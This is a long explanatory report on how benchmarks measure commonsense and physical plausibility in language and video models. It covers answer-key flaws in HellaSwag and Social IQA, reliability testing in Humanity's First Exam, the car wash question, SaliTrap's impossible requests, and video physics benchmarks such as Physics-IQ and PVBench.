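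Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag does not accurately measure common-sense reasoning. Their figures for Qwen 2.5 support a slightly milder conclusion. The model scored 92% with the question and about 70% without it, so most of its score came from the endings alone, but the question added about 22 points. Picking out nonsense without context is also a kind of plausibility judgement, since a reader can doubt the man on the ladder without knowing what came earlier. But it doesn't test whether an answer fits its situation, as when an order for 120 eggs seems sensible until the reader learns that there is no stove.

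The researchers also released a cleaned subset, GoldenSwag. They removed questions with bad grammar, nonsense in the question or the official answer, or several good endings or none. They also removed questions whose endings differed greatly in length, because models tend to prefer longer endings, and every question that at least seven of the ten models could answer without seeing it. This left 1,525 questions, or 15.2% of the original. On GoldenSwag, small models scored below chance without the question, as they should on a sound test. With the question, the larger models scored higher than on the original, so the cleaned version separates strong models even less well.

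### When the official answer is not the most plausible

A benchmark's answer key can be doubtful even when its grammar is flawless. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) took 125 items from Social IQA and 125 from CommonsenseQA, a similar benchmark with five answers per question. Five people rated the plausibility of each answer on its own from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "impossible", 2 "technically possible", 3 "plausible" and 5 "very likely". Nobody saw two answers to the same question.

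In 22.4% of the items, the official answer did not get the highest average rating. In one item, Ash failed a test, then retook it and made up for the failure, and the question is how Ash will feel. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6. All three answers are reasonable, and the official one is not "proud".

Some of these mismatches must be noise, because with only five ratings, one unusual rater can reorder two close answers. When Palta and colleagues showed people all the answers together, the majority agreed with the official one in over 87% of cases. But they also read the mismatched items and found that most had a real defect, usually an ambiguous question or an answer that did not fit it. Most of an equal number of items without a mismatch had no defect. On Social IQA, people picked the official answer for 94.4% of the items without a mismatch and 71.2% of the mismatched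 ones. Nine language models averaged 84.1% and 53.8% on the same two groups.

The ratings also show that the wrong answers in Social IQA are only mildly wrong. The lowest-rated answer to a question averaged 2.12, slightly better than "technically possible", and the second-best averaged 2.88, almost "plausible". A model that misses such an item has often given a reply that would surprise no one. In CommonsenseQA the worst answers averaged 1.43, which is closer to absurd. All the raters lived in the United States, and a later section discusses how much people agree about common sense.

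Palta and colleagues' method comes closer to a plausibility check than the benchmarks they examine. It scores each answer separately, so an evaluator could apply it to a single output without any alternatives. It also requires many ratings, 5,000 for 250 questions.

### Do the scores predict anything else?

Flawed items would matter less if the scores still showed which models have more common sense. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tests whether models that do well on the four benchmarks also do well on other tasks that need the same kind of knowledge, which the paper calls criterion validity.

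Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 open models from six families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Physical IQA and Social IQA, and on a repaired version of each. The repaired versions of HellaSwag (GoldenSwag) and Social IQA drop bad items, while those of WinoGrande (*WinoWhat*, 2025) and Physical IQA paraphrase the originals. Gevers and Daelemans had made WinoWhat with two colleagues. The two also tested the same models on eight further tasks about beliefs, hints, sarcasm, time and physical events, and on three control tests, one of grammar, one of mathematics and logic, and one of graduate-level science.

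A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the models, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated orders to −1 for reversed orders. Each benchmark's average correlation with the eight tasks ranged from 0.25 for WinoWhat to 0.38 for Physical IQA. The clear positive correlations were mostly with False Beliefs, a task about what a person with mistaken information will think, and TRIP, a task about whether a series of physical actions makes sense. A model's rank on a benchmark typically differed from its rank on a task by about six places. Shuffling the 23 models at random would have given an average difference of 7.7 places, so the benchmarks predicted task rankings only modestly better than chance.

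Even the good correlations could simply reflect model size, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Gevers and Daelemans therefore computed partial correlations, removing from both rankings whatever model size, model family and control scores could predict, and comparing what was left. None of the results was statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons. This is only weak evidence that no connection exists, because 23 models are very few for so many controls. The partial correlation between HellaSwag and TRIP, for example, was still large.

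In the last, more practical test, the researchers fitted a formula to five families of models and used it to predict the task scores of the sixth, first from size and control scores alone and then with the common-sense scores added. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Task | What the model must judge | Best R² for accuracy with common-sense scores |
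|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a misinformed person thinks | 0.483 |
| TRIP | Whether physical actions fit together | 0.451 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 0.242 |
| TimeDial | Which time fits a conversation | Positive |
| Implicature | What a speaker hints at | Not positive |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is a request | Not positive |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | Negative |
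| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark is | Negative |

Adding the common-sense scores raised R² by 0.766 for False Beliefs, from about −0.28, and by 0.411 for TRIP, from about 0.04. These gains are large, and TRIP is the task closest to physical plausibility, so the benchmarks do carry some information about it. But the benchmarks' labels were a poor guide to what they predict. Across all pairs, benchmarks were less closely related to tasks on the same subject than to tasks on different subjects.

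### Why repair did not help

The repaired benchmarks predicted the tasks no better than the originals, mainly because most of them ranked the models in nearly the same order as the originals did. For example, if three models score 90%, 80% and 70%, and removing the faulty items raises each score by five points, the new scores are more accurate, but the order is unchanged, and so is every rank correlation with another test. Faulty items change the order only if they lower some models' scores more than others'.

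Models ranked in a different order on WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, and their WinoWhat scores were worse predictors of their False Beliefs scores. The correlation with False Beliefs was 0.883 for WinoGrande and 0.351 for WinoWhat. The paraphrases may have removed a shortcut, but what WinoWhat measured was less related to the False Beliefs task.

Despite both results, a faulty answer key still matters, because a developer needs correct answers to measure how often a model is wrong, even if a bad key would rank the models in the same order. The study shows that cleaning up a multiple-choice test doesn't make it measure anything broader.

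The study also doesn't test whether models can produce sensible answers as well as choose them, because all eight tasks were multiple choice too, scored by the probability of each option. Gevers and Daelemans suspect that False Beliefs and TRIP came out best partly because they resemble the benchmarks most. Some of the task sets are tiny, with only 31 items in CEI. None of the 23 models was a frontier model. The newest date from 2024, and the oldest, Meta's OPT, from 2022. The correlations would probably be weaker among today's leading models, because their scores on these benchmarks are likely to be closer together and small chance differences would determine their ranking.

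### What a near-perfect score shows

In 2019 Zellers and colleagues estimated that, without better methods, reaching human level on HellaSwag would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor. By 2024 the benchmark was close to saturation even for a mid-sized open model, Qwen 2.5, which scored 92%, less than four points below people. On WinoGrande, according to *WinoWhat*, GPT-4 had reached 87.5% by 2023, against 94% for people. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than either model, so these figures are a lower bound on their scores.

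Saturation is real progress, even though the test was imperfect. A model that almost always prefers the trash bag to the tin can has learned a great deal about objects that the models of 2019 had not. But some of the last few points may come from learning quirks of the test. If roughly 4% of HellaSwag's official answers are wrong, as Claude's disagreements suggest, a model with perfect judgement would score about 96%, and a model could only score 99% by giving some of the wrong answers. The validation questions have also been public for years, so models may have been trained on them.

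The benchmarks are also too coarse to detect rare failures. WinoGrande's validation set has 1,267 questions, and people disagree with the official answer on 6% of them, or about 76. A fault that occurred once in 1,000 answers would affect about one question, and nobody could distinguish it from those disagreements. Newer tests built from questions that people find easy, such as Humanity's First Exam, repeat and vary their questions to look for rare failures.

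## How often do current models fail questions that people find easy?

The best models of late 2026 answer about 97% of simple questions correctly on a single try, even when researchers pick questions that earlier models got wrong. Models from earlier in the year scored at most 54.8% on everyday requests that contain a hidden impossibility. The two results come from tests that used different models and different methods of choosing questions and marking answers.

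### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models do easy tasks, whereas most benchmarks measure the hardest tasks a model can do. Google released the benchmark on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each consisting of an original question, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

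Kelly and colleagues began with posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They left out requests to draw pictures, because text answers are easier to mark objectively. They then wrote new questions, each testing a single skill. Each question had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and failing it had to look absurd given the model's other abilities.

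In May and June 2026, five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answered each candidate seed question four times. To keep a question, the researchers also required at least one of the 20 answers to be wrong.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four human raters correctly answered each seed question in the final set. On a single attempt, the raters averaged 90.8% and the five best models scored between 96% and 98%.

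### Sixteen correct answers

The benchmark has four main measures. The table shows the results for the five best of the 18 models.

| Measure | What it counts | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Correct answers on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | Families that the model solves at least once in repeated tries | 100% |
| Family pass⁴ | Families in which all 16 answers are correct: four tries on each of four prompts | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |
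| Family Reliability Gap | Family pass@4 minus family pass⁴ | 7.6 to 19.5 points |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass⁴, 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The lowest score among the 18 models was 18.6%.

The models answered each prompt six times, two more than the measure requires. The usual formula for such scores gives the chance that four of the six answers, picked at random, are all correct. If *c* answers are correct, this is the number of ways to choose four from *c*, divided by the 15 ways to choose four from six. The chance is 100% for six correct answers, 5/15 or 33% for five, 1/15 or 7% for four, and zero for fewer. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four prompts. If Kelly and colleagues used this formula, a single wrong answer among a family's 24 reduces its score from 100% to 33%.

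The pass⁴ measure covers 16 answers, as Faisal explains and Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also indicates. The name can easily mislead because it suggests four tries. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely, its chance of four correct answers in a row is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, which is close to the average of 85.8%. Its chance of 16 in a row is only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%.

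The leading models are much more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, which would give a family score of 70% with independent errors, but it scored 92.4%. The scores are higher because wrong answers are concentrated in a few families. In 100 families with 16 answers each, a 3% error rate means 48 wrong answers. If these were scattered at random, about 39 families would contain at least one. If only 14 families contain any, as the average score suggests, those families have an average of three or four wrong answers each.

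At a 3% overall error rate, most users will get reliable answers to most easy questions, but someone who asks one of the difficult kinds will get a wrong answer about one time in five. An evaluator who asks each question only once can easily miss this weakness.

Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on one try could still fail most tasks with many steps. If each step had an independent 3% chance of error, a 23-step task would fail slightly more than half the time. But the errors in this benchmark are clustered, so an agent could do far better on a task that avoids its weak spots and far worse on one that repeatedly relies on them. The benchmark doesn't directly test performance on multi-step tasks, because all of its prompts are single exchanges.

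### Wrong answers that sound plausible

Only four of the 136 families, or 16 prompts, test common-sense and physical reasoning, such as how gravity works or whether an object still exists when out of sight. Two more cover cause and effect. A model that failed all four common-sense families and solved every other one would still score 97% on family pass⁴. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score is equivalent to failing about ten families, but it doesn't show whether any of the four common-sense families were among those it failed.

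Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of all wrong answers. According to Rojas, 31% of wrong answers come from misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% come from miscounting objects. Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, so they cause more than their share of errors. Giving a model more time to reason helps much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

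Most of these errors are plausible but wrong. If four mugs in a picture have no steam and a model answers "five", nobody could reject the answer without looking at the picture, so a plausibility check that reads only the text would pass it. Kelly and colleagues call such failures absurd because the same model can solve hard mathematical problems.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence of how reliably models do simple tasks, but weak evidence of how often they say something senseless. Questions about everyday plans are more relevant to the latter.

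### The car wash question

One such question spread widely in early 2026. A user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk. Walking such a short distance is usually sensible, but here the advice is absurd and lacks situational fit, because he can't use the car wash without taking the car there.

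*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that Opper AI asked 53 models a question about a car wash, and most recommended walking. One question can reveal a fault in many models, but it provides little evidence of how common such faults are across other subjects.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) studied what would correct the answer. Jo works on InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, and had noticed that it answered "drive" when other systems answered "walk". InterviewMate's instructions include STAR, a method for answering interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result. Jo changed the distance in the car wash question to 100 metres and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

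The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same question. The table combines the results.

| Model | Instructions | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
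| Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Adviser, plus STAR | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | InterviewMate's full instructions, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | InterviewMate's full instructions, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

Telling Sonnet 4.5 that the car was parked in the user's driveway helped much less than having it write down the task first. With STAR alone, the task it wrote down was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. A language model writes each word based on the words before it, so writing that the car needs to be moved makes "drive" the natural conclusion.

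InterviewMate's full instructions also contain STAR, along with more than 60 lines of other rules, such as leading with specifics. Jo argues that these rules make the model give its conclusion before it reasons. One answer began "Short answer: Walk." and then gave a STAR analysis that correctly identified the need to bring the car. Jo's explanation fits that answer, but the full instructions differ from the short ones in dozens of lines, so the comparison cannot show which line caused the failures. The two user profiles also gave different results with the same rules.

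The samples are so small that 17 correct answers out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 64% and 95%. Jo credits the facts about the user with adding 10 percentage points to the result with STAR, and the further background with adding another 5, but these gains amount to two answers and one answer. The much larger difference between 17 correct answers with STAR and 6 with the facts alone is unlikely to be due to chance. Both studies use one question and one family of models, so they do not show that STAR would help with other questions.

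Jo's scoring also went wrong at first. The program looked for the words "walk" and "drive", but most answers discussed both, so it could not classify them and gave every set of instructions a score of zero. Jo replaced it with one that looks for phrases that make a recommendation.

One model answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with ten lines of instructions, but only 6 times out of 40 with a product's full instructions. A developer who tests a model without the product's full instructions may therefore get a very different failure rate from the one customers experience.

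### A hundred easy questions

BrainBench extends the car wash question to 100 questions in 20 categories, and each category tests for a particular shortcut that a model might take. One question is whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. Another is whether to walk or sail to a dock where a boat is due for repair.

Tang tested eight Claude and GPT models. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did best, with 80.3% of answers correct, and GPT-4o did worst, with 39.7%. Questions in which the user has to bring an object along, like the one about the boat, formed one of the two hardest categories, with an average score of 40%. All eight models failed three questions on every try and solved another ten every time.

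Extended reasoning raised overall scores by only about three points, and it lowered scores in some categories. GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics questions fell by 26.7 points with extended reasoning. However, each category has only five questions, so one or two of them can change its score substantially.

Tang also measured consistency, the share of questions that a model answers correctly every time. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning scored 74.0%. Tang describes ten runs per question but reports 300 answers per model, which would be three runs. The published figures fit three runs better. A change of 26.7 points in a five-question category equals four of the 15 answers from three runs. Ten runs would give 50 answers, and scores could then change only in multiples of two points. The consistency score therefore probably requires three correct answers in a row, a much easier test than the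 16 in Google's benchmark.

Here too, the errors cluster on particular questions. If errors were independent, a model with 80.3% accuracy would answer only 52% of questions correctly three times in a row. BrainBench has no formal human baseline, so the claim that people find its questions trivial rests on Tang's judgement.

### Requests that rest on something impossible

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests the same weakness on a much larger scale with SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests in Chinese. Each asks for help with a plan that cannot work, and surrounds the impossible part with details that invite a calculation. Wu and colleagues call the tendency to follow such details "salience bias".

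The requests contain four types of trap. In 195 of them, a tool lacks a property that the plan needs, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. In 164, the surroundings stop a tool from working, as when someone tries to light a lighter 50 metres under water. In another 301, the plan ignores the order of time or the limits of the body, such as studying next week to improve the mark on an exam that is already over. In the largest group, 485 requests, someone offers an institution something it will not accept, such as a photograph of banknotes as payment. The first two types mostly test physical fit, and the last mostly tests situational fit. None tests whether an answer fits a historical period.

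In one request, a user wants to know how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand 120 metres in an open funnel, what the trips will cost, and the best schedule. Each load may weigh up to 8 kilograms, and each trip costs 8 yuan. The arithmetic is easy and gives 38 trips at a cost of 304 yuan, but the sand would run out through the bottom of the funnel.

A judge model gives each answer one of five labels. The answers in the table are invented.

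| Answer to the funnel request | Label | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| The funnel cannot hold sand, so this plan will not work | Strict pass | Yes |
| The funnel cannot hold sand, but here is a plan for 38 trips | Sycophantic compliance | No |
| A plan for 38 trips, with a late remark that the sand would run out | Hijacked | No |
| A plan for 38 trips at 304 yuan, without any objection | Hard fail | No |
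| "I cannot help with this request" | Refusal | No |

The trap avoidance rate is the share of answers that are strict passes. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%, and the lowest-scoring, MiniMax-M2.7, had a rate of 8.8%. All 12 models failed the same 207 requests, or 18% of the total.

Models did worse on requests with more numbers. Wu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the numbers distract the models, which is plausible. But they compared different requests instead of adding numbers to the same request, so the ones with more numbers may be harder for other reasons.

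### Noticing a problem and acting on it

In Jo's first study, about a tenth of the wrong answers stated that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of them read, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive."

SaliTrap measures how often this happens on its own requests. The table combines strict passes with answers that pointed out the trap early but complied anyway. All figures are percentages.

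| Model | Pointed out the trap and declined | Pointed it out early but complied | Total that pointed it out early | Share of that total that complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 68.3 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 67.2 | 32 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 71.1 | 62 |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9 | 42.4 | 66.3 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 39.9 | 40 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 32.6 | 73 |

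The first four models pointed out the trap early about equally often. GLM-5.1 did so slightly more often than Opus 4.7 but avoided only half as many traps, because it usually gave the user the requested plan along with the warning. Weaker models such as MiniMax-M2.7 pointed out the trap less often, and they also tended to give the plan when they did warn the user.

Wu and colleagues report higher compliance figures, 86.2% for GLM-5.1 and 53.1% for Opus 4.7. Their "sycophancy index" divides the number of answers that complied despite an early warning by the total of those and the hijacked answers. The index excludes answers that recognised the trap and declined, so it overstates how often a model ignores a problem it has recognised. Including them in the total lowers the figure for Opus 4.7 to about 20%.

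The published rates are also not quite consistent. For Opus 4.7, the strict passes, early warnings with compliance and hard fails add up to 99.4% of answers, leaving only 0.6% for hijacked answers, but the index implies that about 12% were hijacked. The hard-fail rate of 31.1% most likely includes them, in which case Opus 4.7 raised no objection at all in only about 19% of its answers.

Complying with a request after warning about it is more serious for some requests than for others. If a model tells a user that a supermarket will not accept game tokens and then calculates what the bill would have been, the user still has the information they need. An agent that gives the same warning and then sends a worker out with a funnel has acted absurdly. SaliTrap tests only written answers and counts compliance after a warning as a failure in either case.

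### Does the model know better?

A model could fail such a request because it doesn't know that an open funnel leaks, or because it knows but doesn't use the knowledge. To distinguish these causes, Wu and colleagues took the answers from four models that had pointed out the trap but complied, and asked the models again in three ways. They added a hint that the request might be impossible, said outright that it contained a trap, or removed the task and asked only whether the action was possible.

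The models gave a correct verdict in 90.1% to 96.5% of these cases when the task was removed. Just telling them about the trap worked about as well for three models, in about 90% of cases or more, but it worked in only 60.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Wu and colleagues conclude that salience bias comes from suppressed knowledge rather than missing knowledge. This is convincing but unsurprising for the cases they tested, since the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. The experiment leaves out answers that never mentioned the problem. For DeepSeek-R1, it covers the 16.1% of answers in which the model gave an early warning but then complied, but not the 59.7% classed as hard fails. Some of those could come from a real lack of knowledge.

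In Jo's first study, Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases, without special instructions, when Jo followed up its wrong answers with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" This is a little evidence that the model already had the relevant knowledge when it answered wrongly without any warning. Jo admits that the question nearly gives the solution away, but a model that did not know how a car wash works could not have used the clue. A language model in the DoFaiR experiments similarly failed to use what it knew when it identified that only men had taken part in an event but still planned a picture that included women.

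Wu and colleagues also tried a general instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions make the task possible. It raised trap avoidance from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GLM-5.1's hard fails, in which it accepted an impossible plan without comment, fell from 27.1% to 0.4%, but about 42% of its answers still failed in other ways, mostly by complying despite a warning or by giving the warning too late. A stricter instruction to begin with a one-sentence verdict on feasibility helped both models less.

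Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. A model that called every plan impossible and gave a reason that fitted the trap would get a perfect score. The instruction to look for impossible conditions might also cause a model to reject feasible requests, such as carrying sand in a bucket. To find out, evaluators would need a matching set of requests that look odd but can be done.

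### Why the scores are so far apart

The benchmarks selected their questions with very different degrees of severity.

| Benchmark | How the questions were chosen | Best model | Best score on single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam | At least one of 20 answers by five models was wrong | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% |
| BrainBench | Written around known kinds of failure | Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning | 80.3% |
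| SaliTrap | Rewritten until a model failed, and kept only if the failure recurred | Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% |

A single wrong answer was enough for a question to pass the filter for Google's benchmark. If each answer had a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers would be 46%. Questions that models nearly always get right could therefore easily pass the filter.

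SaliTrap's filter was much stricter. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns answering the draft requests. If the model avoided the trap in a request, a rewriting model disguised the trap better. Wu and colleagues then repeated the test five times and kept a request only if the same kind of failure occurred in most of the repeats. A request with a 3% chance of failure on each try would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing at least three of the five repeats. The final set therefore consists almost entirely of requests that at least one leading model fails regularly.

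The same four models are among the 12 in the results, so part of their failure rate is a result of the selection. Claude Opus 4.7 also did the rewriting and judging during construction, and Wu and colleagues do not measure how this affected its score. They say SaliTrap is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

The models also differ. SaliTrap's two best, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, came out in April 2026, and both were on the panel whose mistakes were used to help choose the seeds for Google's benchmark. The top scores on that benchmark came from later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the difference between 54.8% and 97.8% is probably progress, but it is unclear how much, because the two studies have no common test for comparing those models.

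The definition of success also differs. Google's questions have short answers that are right or wrong. In SaliTrap, an answer that correctly identifies the problem still fails if it goes on to do the calculation. If early warnings also counted as successes, Opus 4.7 would score 68.3% instead of 54.8%, and GLM-5.1 would overtake it, scoring 71.1% instead of 27.1%.

### The rate in ordinary use

None of these studies measures how often a model gives an absurd answer in ordinary use. The benchmarks estimate how often a model fails requests of the difficult kind, but the rate in ordinary use also depends on how often users make such requests, which the benchmarks don't estimate. Suppose a model fails 45% of requests like those in SaliTrap. If one everyday request in 1,000 is like that, the model will give about 450 bad answers per million requests. If only one in 100,000 is, it will give four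 or five.

The calculation also leaves out absurd answers to requests that contain no trap. Neither the customer who ordered a Mountain Dew nor the person who wanted cheese to stay on a pizza had asked for anything impossible.

To measure the rate, researchers would have to run a random sample of real requests through a current model, with the instructions it has in everyday use, and have people judge the answers. The sample would need to be large because the failures may be rare. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen answers were absurd, the researchers could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one in 1,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could get that result and still give several hundred absurd answers daily.

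## Can tests detect impossible images and videos?

Google left requests for pictures out of Humanity's First Exam because text answers are easier to mark. A picture or video has no single right version. If a user asks for a ball rolling off a table, clips with many different balls, tables and camera angles would be acceptable, so an evaluator cannot just compare the result with an answer key.

A video can also look realistic while showing an impossible event. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) gave the video generator Runway Gen 3 a scene in which a burning match is lowered into a glass of water. In the generated clip, a candle appears out of nowhere as soon as the flame touches the water, and the match lights it. Each frame looks realistic, so a test that checked one frame at a time would find nothing wrong.

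### Looks, instructions and plausibility

Evaluators need to ask separately whether a clip looks good, whether it shows what the prompt asked for, and whether the events in it could happen. Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsLENS*, found that clips often meet one of the last two criteria but not the other. They gave four video generators a picture of a robot at work and a text that stated something the picture did not show. One text said that the tea in an ordinary pot was as thick as molasses. All four generators produced plausible pours, but none showed thick tea. Another text described a tape dispenser as extremely heavy. In one clip the dispenser correctly stayed put, but the robot's hand passed through it.

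Human annotators rated 47 of 119 such clips as mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of those 47 did not reflect the stated property. Of the 28 clips that did reflect it, 15 were implausible. MAGI, one of the four generators, produced 21 of the 34 plausible clips that did not match the text. It had the highest plausibility ratings but completed only 6.7% of the tasks, because its robots often barely moved. A test that scored only plausibility would therefore give high scores to a generator whose robots do almost nothing.

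*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a joint score. People rated each clip from 1 to 5 for agreement with the prompt and, in a separate task where they did not see the prompt, for physical common sense. A clip succeeds only if it gets at least 4 on both. Wan 2.1, the best of seven generators in early 2025, succeeded 32.6% of the time. Bansal and colleagues decided against scoring physics only on the clips that followed their prompts, because a generator that followed one prompt in 1,000 and got the physics right that once would have scored 100%.

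### Physics-IQ: filming the answer

Physics-IQ uses footage of real experiments as its answer key. Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluid dynamics, optics, thermodynamics and magnetism. They filmed each one twice from three camera angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives either one frame or the first three seconds, usually with a text description, and has to produce the next five seconds. Software then compares the result with the real footage, without a human or AI judge.

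*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and gave it a new scoring formula. One scene, in which a rubber duck stands in the middle of a chain of dominoes, can illustrate the formula. The generator receives the frame in which the first domino has tipped but not yet touched the second. In the real film, the duck interrupts the chain, and only the dominoes to its right fall.

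Suppose a generator makes the whole chain fall, as if the duck were not there. The software marks every part of the frame where something moves. If the movement covers 400 small squares in the real film and 800 in the generated clip, including the same 400, the overlap is 400/800, or 0.50. Two real takes of the same experiment also differ slightly, so the software divides this figure by the overlap between them. It adjusts the scores for timing and amount of movement in the same way. For pixel error, where lower is better, it divides the error between the real takes by the generated clip's error. The values below are invented.

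| What the software compares | Generated clip and film | Two real takes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where things move | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50/0.80 = 0.63 |
| Where and when they move | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.24/0.60 = 0.40 |
| Where and how much they move | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35/0.70 = 0.50 |
| Error in the pixels | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.002/0.008 = 0.25 |

The average is 0.44, or 44 out of 100, which is higher than any model's average in the audit, although an ordinary viewer would reject the clip at once. The score measures how closely a clip resembles one real outcome, so a clip can match it in many ways and still get the essential event wrong.

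The opposite error is also possible, because an experiment can have more than one plausible outcome. In another scene, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The original prompt did not mention the ball's speed, and in one generated clip the ball stopped. A slow ball might do that, but the clip did not match the film, so Rädsch and colleagues added a hint about the speed.

The audit found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and movement unrelated to the physics, such as a turning platform, in 59. Twenty videos had both problems, so 108 (55%) needed repair, although the audit's summary gives 57.6%. The repairs changed the ranking.

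| Model | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

A model's score can depend heavily on camera movement, because the software assumes a still camera and drift makes the whole scene seem to move. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original benchmark in a single run in October 2025, but averaged 12.7 with the same prompts in April 2026. Prompts that described a fixed camera and the experiment in more detail raised the average to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two dates, but the lower score does not show that Sora 2 became worse at physics.

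### PVBench: measuring objects in the clip

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, checks generated clips against physical laws, so it doesn't require footage of the correct outcome. It uses specialised vision models to measure properties of the objects in a clip, such as their size, position and speed. For example, a ball rolling along a level floor breaks these laws if it speeds up without a push, because its energy has increased without a cause.

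PVBench has 600 scenes, each with two prompts for generating video, one using text alone and the other using text and a picture. It scores 46 aspects of a clip, 25 of them physical. Software computes 17 of the physical scores from measurements alone, a judge model gives four, and the other four combine both methods. Materials and changes of state, such as melting, are especially hard to measure, and their scores still depend on a judge model.

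The table shows the results for videos generated from text. "Materials" also includes heat, light and magnetism, and "mechanics" covers forces, stability and the conservation of momentum and energy.

| Model | Follows the prompt | Visual quality | Geometry | Materials | Motion | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
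| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 18.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 28.9 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 50.6 | 16.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 27.4 | 52.2 | 18.7 |

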